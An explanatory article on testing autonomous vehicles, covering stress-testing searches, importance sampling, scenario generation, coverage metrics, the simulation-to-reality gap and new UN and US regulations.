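M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the six numbers are from their expected values, relative to their usual spread. If the pedestrian holds her course and the sensors make no errors, M is 0 and the step has no penalty. A step with M = 3 has a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.4.

All rewards are zero or negative, so the search looks for the smallest total penalty. An attempt that ends with the pedestrian 5 m from the car loses 15,000 points and one that ends 2 m away loses 12,000, so the search moves towards near misses and then collisions. Once it has found a collision, it can improve its score only by finding one that involves less unusual behaviour.

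The best total was −1.7 in one of the three crossings that Koren and colleagues tested. The pedestrian started a little way back from the road and walked almost straight across, and the car hit her because its software ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb. Making the car look beyond the kerb would fix this defect. In the other two crossings, the best totals were −62 and −52, and a pedestrian turned towards the car and was hit. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for those collisions and say that such cases don't help a designer improve the car.

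These scores are reliable only if the pedestrian model is accurate, and it assumes that people on average keep walking as they were, even when a car is about to hit them. The results also depend on the search algorithm. Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences by trying them out. Reinforcement learning found a less unusual collision than tree search did in all three crossings. It needed under 1% as many simulator steps as tree search in two of them, but 43% as many in the crossing with the real defect.

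### The search has an objective of its own

The search for failures has its own reward, separate from the tested car's objective, and that reward determines which failures the engineers see. Corso, Du and colleagues showed this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) by changing the search's reward while leaving the car unchanged. Their scenario had two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. They ran the search to find 25 failures, counting very close approaches as well as collisions. In all 25 failures found with the original reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it.

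They then added a bonus for failures in which the paths differed from those of failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, the 25 failures were:

| Kind of failure | Original reward | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The car's braking was just as poor in the first search, but an engineer who ran only that search would have seen no evidence of it.

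In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for more than a set fraction of the drive. The original search had mostly found collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision found, and in most of them for over a quarter of the drive. In one collision, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

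A search restricted to RSS violations also misses failures that RSS does not cover, such as the Cruise car's failure in 2023 to anticipate a collision between two other road users.

### Importance sampling with numbers

The number of crashes in a search is not a crash rate, because the search makes crashes common on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers draw drives from an altered distribution q, in which dangerous events are more common than in natural traffic p, and give each drive x the weight p(x)/q(x). *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, a 2017 paper on the method, sets out the identity behind it. With I(x) equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise,

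P(crash) = Σ I(x)p(x) = Σ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x)

The right-hand side is the average weighted number of crashes when drives come from q.

Take an invented case in which a driver cuts in dangerously on one drive in a million, and the tested car always crashes when this happens. The testers make the cut-in happen on one drive in a hundred. Each of these crashes then gets the weight (1/1,000,000)/(1/100) = 1/10,000. In 10,000 drives they should see about 100 crashes, and the estimated rate is

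100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is the natural rate. To see 100 of these crashes in ordinary traffic, they would have to simulate about 100 million drives. If a better car avoids three crashes in four, the testers see about 25 and the estimate falls to one in 4 million.

Testers can't confirm the one-in-a-million figure in the simulation, so they must get it from recorded traffic or a model. If such cut-ins actually happen once in 100,000 drives, the estimate is ten times too low, and simulating more drives will make it more precise without correcting the error.

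### When the sampling misses a kind of crash

Suppose the car also crashes whenever a cyclist falls in front of it, which adds one crash per million drives and brings the true rate to two in a million. The testers haven't thought of cyclists, so they don't change the probability of a fall, and there is a 99% chance that no cyclist falls in their 10,000 drives. They then see only the 100 cut-in crashes and report a rate of one in a million, half the true rate. The estimate also looks fairly precise, because 100 crashes would usually put the margin of error at about 20%.

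This error would eventually disappear with enough drives, but not if the simulator can't produce a falling cyclist at all. The weighted average equals the true rate only if q(x) is above zero for every drive that could occur naturally and end in a crash. Testers can check this for the crashes they know about, but they can't tell from the sampled drives whether the simulator leaves out another kind.

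### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling gets harder as drives get longer. The weight of a drive is a product of probability ratios, one for each decision by each surrounding driver, and a simulation may require ten decisions a second. If testers change the probabilities of all those decisions, a few drives end up with enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

Feng and colleagues change very few of the surrounding cars' action probabilities. All surrounding cars follow a model of natural driving fitted to recordings from Michigan. When a crash is possible, a hand-designed measure of danger selects one car and one hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and a neural network sets the probability that the car carries it out. At all other moments the probabilities are natural, so the ratio of natural to altered probability is 1 and the importance weight doesn't change.

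The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 for a drive without a crash and a penalty for a drive with one. The penalty is the product of two weights, one for the network's current policy and one for the policy that generated the drive. Averaged over many drives, this penalty is the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change. The penalty is large for crashes that are fairly common in natural traffic but that the network rarely samples, so training makes those crashes more frequent in the test.

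If the network's own policy generates the training drives, it can avoid penalties under this reward by leaving out a manoeuvre that causes crashes. The variance then looks low because the crashes never appear. When Feng and colleagues tried this version, it underestimated the crash rate. They fixed the problem by generating all training drives with a separate, fixed policy that chooses the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

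Feng and colleagues call their method "dense" because it deletes uninformative moments from the training data and joins up the rest. Most moments on a motorway contain no information about crashes because nothing a nearby driver does could cause one soon. On a two-lane motorway, the method discarded 99.78% of all time steps. Feng and colleagues prove that removing moments that can't affect the outcome leaves the average learning signal unchanged and doesn't make it noisier. In practice they identify these moments only approximately, so the method could discard a relevant moment and miss a way for a crash to happen.

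These are the numbers of drives that each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
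| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The result for the 400 m motorway is the best supported, because Feng and colleagues checked it against 234 million ordinary drives. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but the weighted crash rate matched the rate from the ordinary drives, as did the breakdown by crash type and impact speed. The same trained traffic also worked for a second driving policy, where it sped up the estimate about a thousandfold.

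The test-track figures need more caution. A real Lincoln drove around an empty track while its software received simulated cars as if they were real. Even with the speed-up, the full traffic model would have required about ten thousand laps, so the team used a simpler one. The resulting crash rates apply only to that simpler traffic, and checking them would take 25 million laps, which is infeasible. The speed-ups also don't count the computation used to train the network.

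Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the rate in the simulated natural traffic, though some simulated failures don't reproduce on the road. Their tests vary the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. The team mentions weather as a possible extension that would need large amounts of new data.

### Plausible and avoidable crashes

Feng and colleagues also used dense reinforcement learning for falsification, rewarding each crash with 20 points. In one of the resulting scenarios, three cars surround the tested car and block every escape route. *SaFeR* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of unconstrained search, which easily produces inevitable or physically implausible collisions. Its method starts from a learned model of realistic traffic and requires that the tested car can still escape.

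*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) includes natural and physically feasible motion among its search objectives. It reports an 85% collision failure rate, which measures how well the search works, not how often the tested car would crash in traffic. A crash can be unavoidable even when the motion is natural, since real drivers sometimes pull out when it is too late for anyone to stop.

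Avoidability is hard to define. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates scenarios with language models, counts a collision as avoidable if at any instant the car had 5 m of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.8 m. The formula leaves out reaction time. The words "at any instant" make the test even weaker, because a car would pass if it had an open road ten seconds before someone rammed it from the side. The paper treats avoidability in this sense as only weak evidence that the car has a fault worth correcting.

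Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. A language model turns a description such as "a car cuts in" into signal temporal logic, and each clause is labelled with the road user it may move. The method first plans the attack against a tested car that doesn't react. It then fixes the attacker's path and looks for a safe response that begins only once the tested car could have noticed the attack. If the method planned both paths at once, the attacker might chase the tested car as it tried to escape, or might be moved away to meet the requirement that the tested car stay safe.

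For cut-ins and sudden braking, separate checking software accepted 284 of 400 attempts, or 71%. It accepted 57% with the best weighted sum of objectives, which was tuned by hand for each type of scenario. When Zeng and colleagues let every clause move any car it mentioned, the acceptance rate fell to 1%.

They then tested whether a car without advance knowledge of the attack could have escaped. In all 284 scenarios, it could avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at no more than 2.0 m/s² once the attack was visible. The model driver in UN Regulation 157 brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², so a policy that crashes in one of these scenarios has failed a fairly easy test. The scenarios are therefore of little use for testing emergencies that require hard braking. The developer can change this by adjusting the constant in the specification that sets how hard the car has to brake.

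The scenarios are less convincing as samples of real traffic, because the method makes the attackers' acceleration and braking differ more from recorded driving. They also have no importance weights, so a policy's failure rate on them can't be converted into a crash rate on the road. But they do expose weaknesses. Learned planners failed more often on them than on the original traffic, and training one planner on them reduced its failures in critical scenarios.

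The method also works much better for some dangers than for others. Zeng and colleagues obtained at least one valid scenario from written descriptions for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that public driving data can represent. But the success rate for turning vehicles was 13% on one dataset and at most 2% on the other.

### What a coverage score leaves out

Zeng and colleagues use a simple measure of coverage: the number of scenario types. Developers use such measures to argue that they have tested a car throughout its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend it to drive. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an influential approach from the PEGASUS project, in which engineers write a scenario template, such as a cut-in on a motorway, and give it parameters to vary, such as speed and gap.

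Suppose a cut-in has three parameters with ten values each. A tester can include every value in ten drives. If the drive with the highest speed also has the widest gap, both parameters have 100% coverage, but no drive combines the highest speed with a narrow gap. Testing every combination takes 1,000 drives, or a million with six parameters.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) distinguishes how much of the ODD the scenarios cover from how much of the recorded driving data they cover. A database could contain every situation in the recordings and still lack snow because nobody recorded any. The paper leaves open how much coverage is enough.

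An average score can also hide gaps in what a scenario generator covers. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores generators from 0.1 to 1 on each of six equally weighted dimensions, including types of road and the presence of pedestrians and cyclists. A generator with the lowest score for pedestrians and cyclists and full marks on the other five dimensions still gets 85 out of 100 (100 × 5.1/6).

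A more basic problem is that every such percentage depends on which variables someone chose to list. Suppose the tested car misses a cut-in only when the sun is low and the road is wet, and the template lists only speed, gap and braking. The tester can run all 1,000 combinations in the simulator's default dry midday weather, report 100% coverage and never see the failure. If the tester then adds ten combinations of sun and road surface, including dry midday, the template has 10,000 combinations and the same drives cover 10% of them. Similarly, tests could fully cover a crosswalk template that varied the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed and the lighting without including what happened in San Francisco, where another car threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane.

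Developers can look for missing items by driving and noting anything not on the list, but the zero-failure bound also applies to unlisted situations. If a million miles of driving turn up nothing new, the rate of such situations is below about 3 per million miles with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 300 in every 100 million miles, a distance over which American drivers cause about one death.

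## Whether a simulated result holds on the road

Even when testers have listed the right situation, the simulator may give the wrong result because its models of the road, traffic, sensors and car are only approximate. Engineers call the difference between a simulated drive and the corresponding real one the reality gap.

### Six components and two errors

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, any of which can differ from reality. The examples are illustrations:

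| Component | What it includes | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout, weather, light | The simulated road is flat and the real one slopes |
| Actors | Other road users and how they behave | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate |
| Perception | Sensors and the data they supply | Simulated lidar returns fewer points |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | The simulator supplies the exact position |
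| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle and the car's motion | Real brakes respond more slowly |
| Control | The onboard computer and the driving software | An office computer runs the software faster |

A single test can mix real and simulated components. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, a real onboard computer receives simulated sensor data. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drives among virtual traffic, as the Lincoln did in Feng and colleagues' test-track experiments. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests on a small vehicle with a camera and lidar. They measured the gaps in actuation, perception and behaviour separately, because making one component real doesn't change the others.

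A tester mainly needs to know whether the gap changes the verdict, meaning whether the car passes or fails. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Real failure found | False alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | False confidence | Pass confirmed |

After a false alarm, engineers spend time on a defect that exists only in the simulator. False confidence is usually worse, since nobody investigates a pass. Testers can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, but they will then get more false alarms.

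### The same crossing in a simulator and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in a simulator and on a real track. Their car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the track, based on lidar scans and photographs.

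The safety rule was G(dist > 2.5 m), where dist is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 m straight ahead is nearly touching the car. The team varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. They simulated 1,294 combinations, and the car broke the rule in 2% of them.

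They then took seven of these tests to the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failing combinations ("marginal"), and two that were surrounded by other passes ("safe"). These are the smallest distances between car and pedestrian in each:

| Test | In simulation (m) | In each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
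| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of scenarios that had failed in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit a dummy. Of the 15 track runs of scenarios that had passed in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The simulator therefore helped the team find real failures quickly.

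Even at 93.3%, many passes could be unsafe on the track, because the simulator produced about 1,268 passes and only 26 failures. If one in 15 of all those passes were unsafe on the track, there would be about 85 unsafe tests among the passes and only 16 among the failures. The true number among the passes is probably lower than 85, because ten of the 15 track runs, including the unsafe one, came from the marginal tests. The two safe tests had no unsafe outcomes in five runs, but five runs are too few to confirm this. Even if 45% of such runs were unsafe, there would be a 5% chance of seeing five safe ones.

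The track results also varied widely from run to run. In the second marginal test, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To separate variation on the track from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took measurements from four of the track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated and real paths were still about 1 m apart on average, and their largest differences were between 5 and 11 on a measure that combines metres and seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope.

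Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched between giving way to her and trying to go first. The team used a version of Apollo from January 2019, so the percentages don't describe current driving software. Track tests take a lot of work, which helps to explain why there are so few comparisons like this one. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half a day on about 25 runs.

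### Why a realistic drive can give the wrong verdict

A gap between simulation and the road changes a test's verdict only if it changes how the car drives enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers need evidence for each of these steps.

A small difference between the simulator and the real car can change a test's result, even if no camera image would show it. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 m to stop once the brakes engage. A pedestrian steps out 20.5 m ahead. In the simulator, the brakes engage 0.10 s after the command, so the car covers 1.5 m before braking and stops with 0.25 m to spare. On the real car the delay is 0.15 s, so it covers 2.25 m before braking and hits her at about 2.4 m/s. If she had stepped out 30 m ahead, the car would have stopped in time with either delay. A visible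 error, such as a sky drawn in the wrong colour, could leave the result unchanged.

If the distance to the pedestrian on the road never differs from the simulated distance by more than e metres, any simulated pass with a margin above e is also a pass on the road. In the third marginal test of Fremont and colleagues, the smallest simulated distance was 5.85 m, which is 3.35 m more than the 2.5 m needed to pass. In the unsafe track run, the smallest distance was 1.94 m, which is 3.91 m shorter than in simulation, so the pass became a failure. The largest simulated margin in any of the seven tests was 3.45 m, while the largest difference between the simulated and real paths was above 5 m in every test. Fremont and colleagues therefore conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

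Matching the output of one component doesn't show that a simulated result will hold on the road. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, trained three lane-keeping networks to drive a car one-sixteenth of normal size and a simulated copy of it. The networks' steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the cars' paths differed. In a closed loop, where each movement changes the network's next input, small differences in how the car moves can build up.

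Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images in 642 simulations and compared the failures with those of the physical car. General image corruption caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car, so the simulator gave false confidence. Small changes designed to mislead the network (adversarial attacks) caused more failures in the simulator, so it gave false alarms. Making all the simulated tests harder, or all of them easier, therefore wouldn't correct both errors.

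Stocco and colleagues report that the networks' uncertainty in simulation still helped them choose physical tests, and that it let them halve the number. Their small car drove on a closed track without traffic, so the results may not carry over to full-size cars in a city. The physical car also couldn't record its distance from the centre of the track, so another network estimated it from camera images. Errors in that estimate may explain part of the measured gap between simulated and physical driving.

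### What researchers measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests, which they selected from 4,195 publications dated 2018 or later. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Nearly all report some kind of evaluation, but the measurements are mostly of sensors and paths:

| What the study compares | Studies |
|---|---|
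| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies measure at least two of these four things, nine measure at least three, and three measure all four. Measuring several doesn't by itself show that a difference in the sensor data changed the driving, which then changed the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies establish that sequence.

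Seven studies in the review examine localization, but none focuses mainly on it. The Cruise crash shows why localization matters. The car pulled over partly because its software had placed it in the wrong lane, and a simulator that always supplies the true position could not reproduce that mistake.

The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. In 80% of the studies, the researchers released no code, data or other material, which makes their results hard to check. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend new benchmarks that pair simulated tests with real ones and report how often each of the four outcomes occurs, with separate figures for tests close to the pass mark.

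### Correcting a simulator's average

A simulator can be useful even if its results are consistently wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method called Sim2Val, which corrects simulated results using tests that engineers have also run in reality. It relies on a statistical technique known as control variates. In its basic form, the estimate is

R + β(S_all − S_paired)

where R is the average real result, S_paired is the average simulated result for the same tests, and S_all is the average over a much larger set of simulated tests. The number β determines how much the simulator affects the estimate.

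Suppose engineers run 100 tests on a track and find that the car leaves pedestrians 3.0 m of room on average. In simulation, the average is 3.4 m for those 100 tests and 3.6 m for 100,000 tests. With β = 1, the estimate is 3.0 + (3.6 − 3.4) = 3.2 m. The simulator overstates the room by 0.4 m, but this error cancels out in the subtraction.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results. With the best choice of β and a very large number of simulated tests, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. If ρ is 0.9, the variance falls to 19%, which is as good as running about five times as many track tests. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 75%, which is as good as running a third more. A simulator's correlation with real results therefore matters more here than how good it looks.

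For this to work, engineers must draw the 100 track tests at random from the same mix as the simulated ones. Fremont and colleagues chose their track tests to include failures, so the formula would need further weighting to apply to their results. The method also corrects only the average and can't identify which of the 100,000 simulated results are wrong.

Engineers sometimes compare results from several simulators. Disagreement is a good reason to run a physical test, but agreement is less informative because the simulators may share the same mistake.

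### Simulators that learn from recordings

In a conventional simulator, engineers build the streets and write formulas for how light and laser pulses reach the sensors. A learned simulator generates some or all of the streets and sensor data with a neural network trained on recordings. Neural rendering reconstructs a recorded street so the simulator can show it from a slightly different position. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image or video remains. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, often in response to the car's actions. Waymo has announced one that generates data for several sensors and lets engineers control what happens in the scene.

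These methods can reproduce a dirty windscreen or a cluttered street without anyone modelling each detail. But the recordings come from cars that mostly drove well. If the tested car swerves onto the pavement, the network has to generate views that few or no recordings contain, and safety tests depend on simulating such drives accurately. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a simulator can match its recordings but be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded path.

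Researchers often measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), or a similar score. An image-recognition network turns each real and generated image into a list of numbers called features, and FID compares the two collections:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m and m′ are the average features of the real and generated images, C and C′ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower score is better. With a single feature, the score becomes (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where s and s′ are the standard deviations.

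FID compares averages over many images, so it can miss rare mistakes. For example, a feature might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. A simulator that gives every image a faint tint, shifting the feature by 0.1, has an FID of 0.01. A second simulator is perfect except that a pedestrian is missing from one image in 1,000, which shifts the feature by 3 in those images. Its FID is about 0.00003. Lower is better, so the second simulator scores more than 300 times better, although its error is much more likely to change whether the car stops.

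Other measures, such as structural similarity (SSIM), compare a generated image with a real image of the same scene. They can detect a missing pedestrian, but they need a real image, and none exists once the car leaves the recorded path. Testers can also run the same object detector on real and generated data and compare the results. This is more relevant to driving, but it still doesn't show whether the whole car would pass or fail.

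Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest four further things to check in a world model:

- whether views from new positions are right,
- whether other road users react sensibly to the car,
- whether the scene stays consistent over time, so that a cyclist who passes behind a lorry comes out on the other side,
- whether the sensors agree, so that the lidar and the camera both register the same van.

They also recommend testing with data that developers did not use to train either the simulator or the policy. If both learned from the same recordings, and those recordings contain no horses, the simulator is unlikely to produce one, and the policy's failure to handle horses will go unnoticed.

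Engineers can learn which differences matter by changing one component at a time. For example, they can keep the traffic and the car's dynamics fixed, replace camera images generated by a learned model with conventionally rendered ones, and see whether the test result changes. AlpaSim, a simulator made of separate modules, supports such tests even when the driving system is a single end-to-end network. If the result changes, the images matter, but engineers still need to compare against a real drive to learn which version is right.

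### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

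The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), both regulations rely more on the manufacturer's own safety work than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and dealing with risks, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. It must also monitor and report on its cars after release.

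The evidence has to combine virtual, track and road tests, and the manufacturer has to show that each test environment is credible and suitable for its purpose. A June 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation would require manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An assessor can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A proposed explanation of Regulation 185, also on GlobalAutoRegs, allows these tests to be virtual if the toolchain is suitable, and they can include conditions outside those in which the car is meant to drive. Regulators have since drawn up guidance on applying both regulations, including guidance on test environments (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026, listed under 13 November).

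The International Organization for Standardization has published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for judging simulators. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, how it was developed, and how testers use it. The second and third levels are useful because nobody can compare every simulated scenario with a real one. An accurate simulator can also give wrong results outside the conditions in which its developers checked it, for instance on ice if they checked only dry roads.

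Manufacturers can use the ISO method to support an application under Regulation 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the standard, welcomed it and said he looked forward to it covering "the latest advances in simulation methods". This suggests the first version may not fully cover learned simulators.

Earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about scenarios the comparison didn't cover. The conclusions a virtual test supports can be narrow. For example, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, allows some virtual tests to assume that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly. A good result in such a test can show that the car brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has detected, but not that it would detect the pedestrian.

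### Approving behaviour without inspecting the mechanism

The European Union has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European regulators responded in three ways to systems they could not fully inspect. They limit approval to the conditions the car was designed to drive in, called its operational design domain. They use scenarios to test the behavior of the whole system rather than individual components. They also rely more on road tests and on monitoring after sale, so testing a car and using it are no longer separate stages. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty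 about these cars, and that regulators instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, in an experiment on everyone who uses the road.

It makes sense to test a car's behaviour because its movement can injure a pedestrian, whatever computation produced it. A behavioural test also works for both a pipeline and an end-to-end network, while a rule about components could become obsolete when developers change the design. For example, an authority could not apply a rule requiring a list of detected objects to a network that doesn't produce one. Driving examiners also assess people by watching how they drive.

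A driving examiner can assume that a person who stops for one red light understands red lights in general, but a network that relies on the brake lights of cars ahead could pass every red-light test in traffic and still fail at an empty junction. Behavioural tests can catch this only if they include an empty junction. Knowing how the network works would help testers choose the scenarios, even if the law judges only the behaviour.

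Eriksson's concern about the public is harder to answer. Test drives alone can't show before release that the death rate is low enough, so the cars must also be monitored afterwards. But monitoring doesn't settle how many cars a company should release while the evidence is still limited, or what should happen when a fault is found. People who cross the street in front of these cars have no say in those decisions unless regulators give them one.

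American regulators want more fixed tests. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. NHTSA has also begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national performance standard, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026). Fixed tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, which depends on an assessor's judgement. But developers can tune a car to pass them, much as researchers can tune a planner to a benchmark.

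### Cars that pass stopped school buses

American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. The details vary by state, but the rule is well known and quite precise, unlike a duty to take "due care", and school buses are common.

Waymo's cars nevertheless "repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses", as Claims Journal reports. Developers cannot reasonably put this down to an event that nobody could have foreseen. The failures alone don't show what went wrong, but simulated and track tests could help distinguish between several possible causes:

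| Possible cause | Simulated tests | Track tests with a real bus |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody included a stopped school bus | No result | Car fails |
| The simulated lights are easier to detect than real ones | Car passes | Car fails |
| The policy treats the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle and drives round it | Car fails | Car fails |

In the first case, the set of scenarios was incomplete. In the second, the simulated results were misleadingly good. In the third, the simulator correctly reproduced the failures, but either the developers released the car despite them or the score missed them. A score can easily miss them if passing a stopped bus carries no separate penalty, because a car that drives past without hitting anyone can still get full marks, and it also finishes its route sooner. Claims Journal's account does not include Waymo's simulated results, so we can't tell from it which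 of these causes, if any, applies.

Engineers who repair such a fault should first check that the old software fails in the simulator. If it passes, the simulator doesn't reproduce the problem, and a pass by the new software is no evidence that the problem is gone. They would then need to correct whatever differs in the simulation, such as the lights, or test with a real bus.

They should also include buses that the car doesn't need to stop for, such as an empty one parked with its lights off. A policy that stops behind every bus would pass all the tests in the table, but it would block traffic and might wait for hours.

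Road data can then provide a further check. Suppose the old software illegally passed one stopped bus in 200 (an invented figure). By the same zero-failure bound that applies to deaths, the new software would have to stop correctly about 600 times in a row before we could say with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A large fleet could reach that number fairly quickly. But if the repair hadn't worked, we would expect about three illegal passes in those 600 encounters, each with children possibly in the road, so it makes sense to test on a track with a dummy first.

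Similar problems have occurred with other temporary signals. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal. In a letter of 8 July 2026, quoted by Mondaq, NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had shown "a clear pattern" of interfering with police officers and other first responders, and mentioned cars that failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and not a rare edge case, but it set no performance standard. Each of these signals changes what a driver must do on an otherwise ordinary road, so a developer whose cars miss one has good reason to test the others, with real lights and cones as well as simulated ones.

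## Why one objective can produce different driving policies

A car can get a perfect score at red lights without having learned anything about traffic signals in general, or even about red lights. So it may not stop for a police officer's flare, even if its developer expects it to.

### What equal scores leave open

The objective J is an average over drives. If two policies would choose the same action in every situation that can come up in a test, their drives differ only by chance, so they have the same expected return under any reward function. The average doesn't depend on what they would do in other situations.

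A rare situation does affect it, but only slightly. If two policies act alike except on a fraction ε of drives, and their expected returns on those drives differ by at most Δ, then

|J(π₁) − J(π₂)| ≤ εΔ

Suppose two policies differ only in that one runs red lights at empty junctions and the other stops. If such a junction comes up on 1 drive in 10,000 and the penalty for running the light is 50 points, their expected scores differ by 0.005 points. A benchmark of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no such junction, in which case it can't distinguish the two policies.

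Policies that behave differently can also get equal scores. In the CARLA example, the car that hits a pedestrian scores the same as the one that stops halfway through its route. Even two policies that behave alike in every test may be responding to different cues.

### A stopped car at every red light

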